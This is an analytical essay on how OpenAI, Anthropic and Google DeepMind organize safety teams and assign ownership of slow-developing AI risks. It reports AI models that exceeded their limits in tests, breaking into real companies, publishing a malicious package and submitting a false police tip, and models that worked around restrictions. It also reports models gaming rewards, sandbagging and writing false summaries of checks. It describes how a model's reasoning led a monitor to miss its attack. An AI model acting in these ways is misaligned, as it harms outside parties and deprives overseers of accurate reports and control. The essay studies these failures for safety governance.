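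Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company. He said some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. But by his count, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at OpenAI in August 2024. John Schulman, the alignment lead, was among those who had left. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", although he couldn't speak for all of them.

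Alignment research continued without many of the people who knew it best. It is less clear what happened to Superalignment's goal, which had a deadline of July 2027. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who took it over. It's also hard to see who inside the company would have kept asking for the promised computing power after the team was gone.

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee the same month to advise its board, but that didn't provide much continuity either. Five senior employees joined it alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive. By April 2025, only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs, according to the same newsletter, by then called Obsolete.

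### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for advanced AI, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. In a message to colleagues that The Obsolete Newsletter transcribed, Brundage said the economic research group would move to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. He said the other staff would join various teams, and some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building.

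The economists probably had the smoothest handover, because they moved as a group to a manager with a closely related job. Their work is also relevant to gradual disempowerment, since knowing how much of the economy's income people still earn by working would help measure it. The receiving teams decided which of AGI Readiness's other work to continue.

Mission Alignment lasted less than two years. It was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The Next Web reported that he had left by August. Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team now does some of the same work, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have called it a successor.

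Handovers can lose work even when everyone acts in good faith. If each receiving team keeps 70% of the projects it inherits, about half survive two handovers and a third survive three. Managers are most likely to drop projects with no deadline and no customer, and a lot of work on slow risks has neither.

Brundage said he left OpenAI because he wanted to publish more freely and the company's limits on publication had "become too much." He didn't cite neglect of safety as a reason. He did write that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reported that his departure contributed to the resignation of Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher and close colleague.

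### One executive for safety and research

In the July 2026 merger, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan reports that Heidecke's job had included model alignment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. That job combined parts of the work three separate teams had done in 2023, so OpenAI had moved away from dividing safety work by time horizon well before the merger.

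The merger formally removes the gaps between time horizons, since Glaese is responsible for the safety of all current and future models. But a slow risk can still go unattended inside a large department. A manager who must find staff for both a launch in three weeks and a trend that may matter in three years will usually prioritize the launch.

Glaese also has two duties that can conflict, because research leaders want training to go faster and safety leaders sometimes need it to stop. A single executive can resolve that conflict quickly, in favor of either speed or safety. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August under this arrangement, which is evidence in its favor, although The Next Web notes that the company hasn't said who made the decision.

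Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, also left that summer, less than a year after joining, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026).

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI said it was streamlining ahead of its initial public offering, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The newspaper added that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

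On August 18, OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that, as Engadget understood it, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Engadget apologized for its original story. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

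In both accounts, different people lead on different subjects, and neither account mentions a new head of Preparedness. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. If OpenAI is right, the team was not disbanded, but it still lost the one person whose whole job was to look across all its subjects. Jain can also do that, while running the rest of the company's safety work.

OpenAI's Preparedness team had rarely had stable leadership. Palazzolo reported the first change of leader in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, and Obsolete reported the second.

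| Period | Head of Preparedness | What the head did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Worked on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Became an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | No dedicated permanent head | |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Studied the implications of AI that improves itself |

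OpenAI has promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but no head of Preparedness stayed a full year, so whoever leads one review is unlikely to still be in the job for the next. Candela helped prepare the 2025 version and then changed jobs a few weeks before it came out.

OpenAI had also divided the work among teams before. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared it, focusing on areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, while the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. Eight months later, the company advertised for a single head again. The 2026 change therefore looks more like a return to an earlier arrangement than a sudden break, although OpenAI has now divided the work by subject.

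### Risks outside the three subjects

OpenAI has three research leaders, one for each tracked category in its Preparedness Framework. This makes sense because those categories have thresholds that can delay a release, and a biologist is better able than a generalist to judge a biology test. It also means that a risk outside those categories now has neither a threshold nor a leader.

An OpenAI engineer might find an agent that has earned money on a freelancing site and is using the money to rent a server for a copy of itself. The cybersecurity leader could reasonably decline the case because the agent hasn't hacked anything, and the self-improvement leader could decline it because the agent isn't doing AI research. Under the framework, this is autonomous replication, a research category for which OpenAI hasn't named a leader. The engineer could still go to Jain or the Safety Advisory Group,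 and a case this alarming would probably reach them.

A gradual trend is easier to miss. If each new model were slightly better than the last at keeping itself running, engineers might never see a change large enough to report. In 2023, OpenAI told Preparedness to look for "unknown unknowns". A head with no particular subject could at least have assigned someone to plot the trend, but a biology leader's job doesn't include looking for risks outside biology.

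The Safety Advisory Group looks across subjects and receives periodic reviews of the research categories, so it may be the best remaining group to own such a risk. Sandhini Agarwal had chaired it for two months when Obsolete asked about it in April 2025. Its leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A new chair may well question something a predecessor had got used to, but one who leaves after a year will see only a small part of a trend that takes several years.

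OpenAI's public statements up to December 2026 suggest the following successors. "None apparent" means only that OpenAI doesn't seem to have named one.

| Subject | Earlier team | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning superintelligence | Superalignment | Safety teams under Glaese for alignment in general, but none apparent for superintelligence |
| Economic effects of AI | AGI Readiness | Chief economist |
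| Whether OpenAI and society are ready for AGI | AGI Readiness, then partly Mission Alignment | None apparent, though Strategic Futures overlaps |
| Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Preparedness | Three unnamed research leaders under Jain |
| Long-range autonomy and replication | Preparedness | None apparent |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Preparedness | None apparent |

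Deception is less likely than autonomy to be left without an owner, because alignment researchers study it whether or not Preparedness exists. The August 2026 dispute makes little difference to gradual disempowerment, which was never Preparedness's responsibility.

### What people inside have said

In April 2025, a former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people who worked there. "I could never really tell what we had promised," the person wrote, or whether the company had done it, or who was working on it. This is one anonymous recollection, but it directly describes a lack of ownership. When employees can't tell who is responsible for a promise, the company can break it without anyone deciding to.

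Companies can also abandon safety commitments deliberately. That same month, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the company had dropped an earlier commitment to test versions of its models trained to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. He was glad overall that OpenAI had updated its framework, but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

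Other employees knew whom to tell, but telling them didn't help. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two of them emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's account of the incident says that leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board in early July. Both reports can be true, since executives can hear a general warning about weak security and still not know about a particular server. But the general warning had reached people with the authority to act, so poor communication doesn't explain why they didn't act on it.

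David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches before he quit in the fall of 2026, also thinks the problem goes deeper than procedures. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his argument that AI companies take far too little care and that OpenAI rushes from one release to the next. He wants frontier labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken". OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, giving a neglected risk to a new team would achieve little as long as that team had to keep the same launch schedule.

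A company can also lose track of a subject by losing one person. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, Wang had co-led the work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and Balesni had been working on agreements between companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they followed the norms of the time and that the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along.

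The letter warns that colleagues are now "left guessing where the line is", and asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Outsiders can't judge who is right about the dismissals, but the fear the letter describes would be particularly damaging to work on risks without an owner, because that work depends on someone raising a problem outside their job. Two years earlier, Brundage had told colleagues that speaking up almost always has milder consequences than people assume, which some of them may no longer believe.

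### Embedded or separate safety teams

Supporters of embedding want safety staff to work inside the teams that build the models. A central safety team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, as The Next Web points out, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers who build it. Many security organizations have moved their analysts into engineering teams for this reason. OpenAI's failures offer some support for embedding. Its researchers knew about emotional reliance but didn't get a test for it into the release process, and when responders rebuilt the server on July 5, nobody seems to have asked what the agents had learned. If these people had worked together every day, they might have added the test and asked the question.

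Safety research can also help products. Goldman notes that researchers working on future AGI developed some of the most effective methods for controlling today's models, including methods that keep them from writing malware. A lab that isolates those researchers may lose some of that benefit.

The main argument for a separate team is independence. An embedded researcher who wants to delay a training run may have to ask a manager whose success depends on finishing it. A separate team can also keep working on a question when no product depends on the answer this year. And it is easier to hold accountable, because regulators, reporters and staff know who made the decision.

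Moving safety staff away from research has drawbacks too. In 2026 Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. OpenAI's critics also worry about independence, but because its safety staff moved closer to research. Distance from research probably matters less than who sets the team's budget and whether the team can stop a release.

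For a risk with established tests, such as help with biological weapons, embedding safety specialists in the teams that develop the model seems the better choice, because they are close to the model and OpenAI has already decided who can hold the model back. The case for a separate team is stronger for risks that develop slowly, because there is no launch date by which the company must make a decision. But a separate team still depends on the rest of the company for resources, and Superalignment struggled to get the computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

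## Labs that divide the work by function

Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly divide safety work by function, meaning the kind of work each team does, yet they also appear to have risks without a clear owner. Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, and the company took months to find out. Neither lab has publicly named a clear owner for gradual disempowerment. This suggests that dividing work by time horizon was not the main reason some risks had no owner at OpenAI, although three labs are a small sample and differ in many other ways.

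### Anthropic's teams

Anthropic spreads its safety work across at least six teams:

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Studying how models behave, training them to behave better and investigating incidents |
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model |
| Frontier Red Team | Testing models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking |
| Safeguards | Building filters and monitoring against misuse |
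| Societal Impacts | Studying how people use Claude and how it affects them |
| Security | Protecting the models and the company's own systems |

None of these teams is assigned a time period. If a model starts deceiving people, the Alignment team is responsible whether the model is in training, in testing or on sale. Under OpenAI's 2023 arrangement, the same problem would go to one team if sorted by date and another if sorted by type of harm.

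Dividing by function creates other boundaries, though. Testing a model's hacking ability takes people who understand hacking, people who can secure the test environment and people who know how the model might misbehave. At Anthropic, those people may work on three different teams, and an outside company may have built the environment.

### What Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It has thresholds for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, helping them make novel ones, and automating AI research and development. Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

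Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have a threshold for manipulation or gradual disempowerment. Anthropic still has to assess manipulation because it, like the other two labs, has signed the EU's code of practice.

Misalignment gets much more attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a separate threat and defends its assessment with eight claims. For example, the company argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout that no one has noticed. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if either claim were wrong.

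OpenAI's frameworks barely applied to the hypothetical five-day model that deleted safety records. Anthropic's argument addresses harm from internal use separately and includes an unreleased model called Model 2. The company also describes a review before internal deployment. Under this approach, somebody would at least have had to consider the five-day model, though there is no guarantee that anyone would have stopped it.

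Anthropic also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model performs slightly worse than it could on many tasks. This is close to slow-onset deception. The company admits that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

As one supporting argument, Anthropic reasons that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That is decent evidence if a new model closely resembles the last, but it could miss a slow decline in alignment across generations.

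Anthropic has both narrowed and widened the scope of these reports over time. Its 2025 pilot report on sabotage left out sycophancy and "test-hardcoding" (writing software that passes a test without solving the problem). Keeping a first report short was reasonable, but by 2026 the company suspected that cheating of this general kind had contributed to much more serious behavior.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as outside reviewers for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the company's reasoning much better than its evidence.

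SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, citing the summer's incidents. It isn't clear what a further rise would oblige Anthropic to do. Its goals for known dangers can be much more precise. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early. Nobody has set a target like that for gradual disempowerment, and it would be hard to define one.

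### Google DeepMind's teams and framework

Google DeepMind divides some of its work by time as well as by function, so it is a less clean comparison than Anthropic. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described an AGI Alignment group, with teams for subjects such as interpretability, and a Frontier Safety group that tests for dangerous capabilities. A separate Gemini Safety team handled safety training for the company's current models. This separation looks a little like OpenAI's division between present and future systems, although all these groups belonged to one organization.

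Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The September 2025 version has levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for AI research and for harmful manipulation. The company added manipulation that year, a few months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two labs reached opposite conclusions about much the same danger, which suggests that OpenAI's decision depended more on its criteria than on the nature of the risk.

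Google DeepMind's manipulation level concerns a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. That includes effects that build up over a long conversation. But the level describes something one model does to people, so it wouldn't cover a ministry that gradually hands its work to AI.

For deception, the framework has two exploratory levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the lab can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The lab plans to respond by automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the second level, this monitoring would no longer be enough, and the lab was still researching what would work. These levels are more specific than OpenAI's research categories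 because they connect a finding to a response.

Google DeepMind covers autonomy mainly as part of AI research capability, as OpenAI does in its tracked categories, so an autonomous model that was poor at research would get less attention. Google DeepMind also plans to review the safety case for a model that reaches its advanced research levels before using that model internally at large scale.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

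On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its own test records for something similar. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments, and neither it nor Anthropic knew about the mistake.

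In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it identified the target as real.

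In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had missed the incident in July because it overlooked one set of records in its first search, and it found those records only while collecting material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other incident as serious.

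In all four cases, a single copy of Claude worked on its assigned task and did not try to hide evidence of its actions. But these runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so they are real examples of harm from models that can work for a long time without direction and are far from superintelligent.

The July incident at the UK's AISI makes it harder to blame everything on the misconfiguration, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, because most of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet. But the incident suggests that sealing the environments both prevented harm and hid a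 problem with the model.

### How long detection took

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January 2026 | August | 7 months |
| Earliest of the three July disclosures | April | July 24 | 3 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | 10 weeks |

OpenAI had taken nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, with the help of a security alert. Anthropic had no such alert. Its July disclosure covered three organizations, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. If OpenAI had not disclosed its incident, Anthropic might have gone months without looking.

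Once Anthropic looked for the incidents, it took a day to find them. The company had the evidence all along, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, although it watched some high-risk tests in real time. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six in which Claude attacked a real company, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. Checking whether the environment could reach the internet would have taken much less work and would have revealed the mistake before the first run.

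Anthropic had spent much of the spring on security. It made hardening its defenses a priority in early April, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It also expanded its monitoring of agents that staff used internally. Anthropic has concluded that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

This looks like a gap between functions. Security work focused on Anthropic's own systems, while the test environments belonged to a partner and contained nothing valuable. People could easily have assumed that a fictional network needed less protection, and Anthropic hasn't said who was responsible for confirming that it was sealed. But the gap is also partly related to the stage of a model's lifecycle. Anthropic ran these tests without the filters it ships to customers, to measure what the models could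 do. It later found that the filters would have blocked the first three incidents. OpenAI had also left this weak point.

### Two accounts of the cause

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this account, Claude attacked real companies because it believed what Anthropic had told it about the simulation.

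Six weeks later Anthropic changed its mind and decided that Claude had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic admitted that it should have been more careful about judging what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

The evidence for the second account is fairly strong in the case of Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, though it did become more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to think the systems were real.

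The research model had been the most encouraging case in July because it stopped its attack on its own. When the researchers reran that part of the incident, however, it continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic had hoped, based on the first outcome, that newer models behaved better. That may still be right, but one run was not enough evidence.

Anthropic had described both problems in reports on earlier models and had a team whose job was to study them. Yet by its own account, it hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely or measuring it across training runs before the incidents. It also hadn't tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. By the four tests of ownership, the biggest failure was in measurement.

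When Anthropic finally measured biased reasoning across its models, it found that such reasoning had generally been falling, although Mythos 5 did worse than the model before it. Until then, the company would not have known if biased reasoning had been rising for a year.

### A decision about Mythos 5

Anthropic never found a single root cause, but one decision during training probably contributed. The company had created training exercises that gave Claude an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting that the task was impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and a second without them. The second also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions.

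Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. Anthropic therefore released the second version. It now says that removing the exercises was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information".

The decision resembles OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, where people also preferred the version that turned out to be worse. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had a relevant test, but its results were too noisy to be conclusive. Neither company's mistake had much to do with how it divided its teams by time horizon. Both companies had to weigh a clear benefit to users against weak evidence of a safety problem, and both chose the benefit.

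### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It then built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now commit to rules that include verifying that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirming that the task is solvable and telling the model exactly which targets are in scope.

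The company also added tests based on the incidents. In one simulated version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated investigator was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer models misbehaved only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Still, a model that attacks whenever it thinks its environment is simulated will do damage when it mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

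The new monitoring has a weakness that matters for slow-onset deception. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor the model's actions without its reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. The newer monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

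Anthropic seems to have people with the authority to stop work. In February, months before these incidents came to light, staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the behavior appeared. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them.

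The February case is the best published example of a lab catching something like slow-onset deception while it was still developing. Anthropic hasn't said who made the decision or what rule, if any, required it. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so authority was of limited use when reviewers didn't believe the warning.

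METR is investigating the four incidents under broader terms than it had for its first six days at OpenAI. Its initial agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could ask who was supposed to check the test environments, a question Anthropic's own reviews do not answer.

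### The false tip

On October 9, Anthropic published a further set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data without the required token or payment, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, noted that the cases came from the company's internal use as well as its tests.

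The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model than Mythos 5. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

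Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company told the police on October 7, nine days later and 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police found that their system had marked the tip as spam and that no investigator had received it. They called the delay "unacceptable".

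Anthropic's September search covered many tests unrelated to hacking, but either it didn't include this run or Anthropic didn't consider the run serious enough to report. People looking for break-ins can understandably overlook a completed form. Even a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts depends on someone having decided what counts as harm.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the false tip less well than the other cases, because the model had a vague assignment and a form to fill in, and nothing was blocking it. The company is changing its training to make such behavior less likely, and has cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. It considers the cases far less serious than the earlier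 break-ins and says they had minimal real-world effect.

Google and Meta also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four AI companies had failures of this kind within a few months, although their safety teams were organized in different ways.

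### The three risks at the three labs

The table below applies the four tests of ownership to what each lab has published. Where an entry reads "Not published", the lab may still do the work privately.

| Risk and lab | Named team | Threat model | Measurement | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradual disempowerment** | | | | |
| OpenAI | Strategic Futures | Partial, in its leader's own essays | Not published | Not published |
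| Anthropic | Societal Impacts, for effects on individuals | Partial | Partial, from Claude conversations | Not published |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | Names "structural risks" but sets them aside | Not published | Not published |
| **Slow-onset deception** | | | | |
| OpenAI | Alignment researchers | Partial | Many tests, but no published trend in deception across generations | Has paused a model; threshold not published |
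| Anthropic | Alignment | Yes | Many tests, with biased reasoning compared across generations | Has undone training; threshold not published |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety | Yes | Tests of stealth and awareness of surroundings | Exploratory levels that call for monitoring |
| **Mid-term autonomy** | | | | |
| OpenAI | Not published since July 2026 | Partial | Partial | Mostly depends on a high rating for another danger |
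| Anthropic | Alignment and Frontier Red Team share the work | Yes, including internal use | Partial | Threshold for AI research only |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety | Partial, mainly through AI research | Partial | Levels for AI research only |

All three labs handle gradual disempowerment poorly. Anthropic divides its work by function, yet it has neither a threshold for this risk nor anyone responsible for writing one, which suggests that dividing work by time horizon is not the main cause. All three seem to struggle because no single company can measure the harm.

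Every lab covers deception better than other risks, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover it somewhat better than OpenAI does. The difference between the labs comes more from what each has written about how it would respond than from how it organizes the work. Organizing by subject may help, since an alignment team can follow a problem from one model to the next without handing it over, but OpenAI also has alignment researchers who work across models.

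The best evidence for the time horizon explanation comes from autonomy. Anthropic considers what a misaligned model could do inside the company whether or not anyone plans to release it, while OpenAI's rules cover this far less. Yet OpenAI stopped tracking most of the autonomy category because of its criteria for threat models, almost a year after it dissolved Superalignment. All three labs also have firmer rules for AI research than for other long, independent work.

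### Why the comparison proves less than it seems to

The three labs aren't independent. Jan Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team and joined Anthropic the same month, and researchers at all three labs read one another's frameworks. The EU's code also gives them the same list of risks to assess. If none of the labs has a threshold for gradual disempowerment, that may be partly because they copied the same categories, so counting it as three separate results would exaggerate the evidence.

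Disclosure is even more uneven, so a table like this can make an open company look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic has published long reviews of its mistakes, which makes them easy to find. Google DeepMind has published much less about its incidents, so its blank cells could mean either that nobody owns a risk or that nobody has written about it.

The labs also had different models and different tests. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment and worked together, while Claude used an internet connection that people had left open and worked alone. Anthropic tried a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack on eight of its released models, and none of them carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Training may therefore explain more of the difference between the two incidents than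 how the labs are organized.

Timing also limits the comparison, because OpenAI had already given up its division by time horizon by the summer of 2026. Comparing the labs on that year's incidents therefore mostly means comparing two labs organized by function. A fairer comparison would be between OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024, when OpenAI still had its Superalignment team. But neither company then had models that could work alone for a day, so leaving long-running agents without an owner would have done little visible harm.

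## Ways to assign a risk that fits no team

There are at least four ways to assign a risk that no department covers: a committee with members from several teams; a register that gives each risk a named owner; separate roles for managing, overseeing and auditing risk; and outside investigators or regulators. Moving safety staff between departments doesn't settle who should take such a risk. One imaginary case can show how each of the four ways would work.

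At a hypothetical lab, AI agents end every long job with a written summary for the person who assigned it. Sometimes agents report a check they never ran. This happens in 2 of every 1,000 jobs with one model, then in 4, 8 and 16 with the next three. Each model passes its release tests, which don't compare summaries with what agents did. An engineer notices a few false summaries but doesn't know they are becoming more common. The security team sees no break-in, the product team considers it a minor bug, and the alignment researchers are busy with a model that behaves much worse. At 5,000 jobs a day, the newest model produces 80 false summaries a day, including some for safety tests.

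| Arrangement | Who finds the risk | Who measures it | Who can stop work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-team committee | Whoever brings it to the committee | The teams that report to the committee | The executives it advises | It reviews only what reaches it |
| Risk register | Anyone who adds an entry | The named owner | The owner, if the job includes that power | It holds only risks that someone has named |
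| Three lines | Managers, then risk staff, then auditors | Managers, with risk staff checking | Managers and the board | Each group may rely on the others |
| Outsiders | Usually the company or a victim, after an incident | Investigators, using the company's data | Only a regulator with legal powers | They arrive late and need access |

### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members and chair of the company's Safety Advisory Group. The chair settles disagreements within the group, but the group only advises, and the Preparedness Framework specifies that the group can't "filibuster".

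Much of the group's review work concerns reports on models that OpenAI plans to release. These reports cover the three tracked categories, so testers would mention false summaries only if they thought the summaries affected how to interpret the results. The problem is more likely to reach the group through the periodic reviews of research categories, since one category covers models that undermine safeguards. But someone would first have to decide that an invented check might be deception and not just a bug.

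The engineer could also raise a concern. OpenAI lets any employee report possible violations of the framework, or problems with how the company applies it, and promises to investigate, but false summaries may not violate anything in the framework. The group has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly, but a slow trend would have to wait for a periodic review.

If the trend did reach the group, members from security and alignment would see the same evidence, and one might recognize what the other had missed. The group can recommend long-term investments, so it could propose that one team count false summaries for every new model. It also tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That makes sense for a launch decision, but the least disruptive recommendation for a slow risk is usually to study it further.

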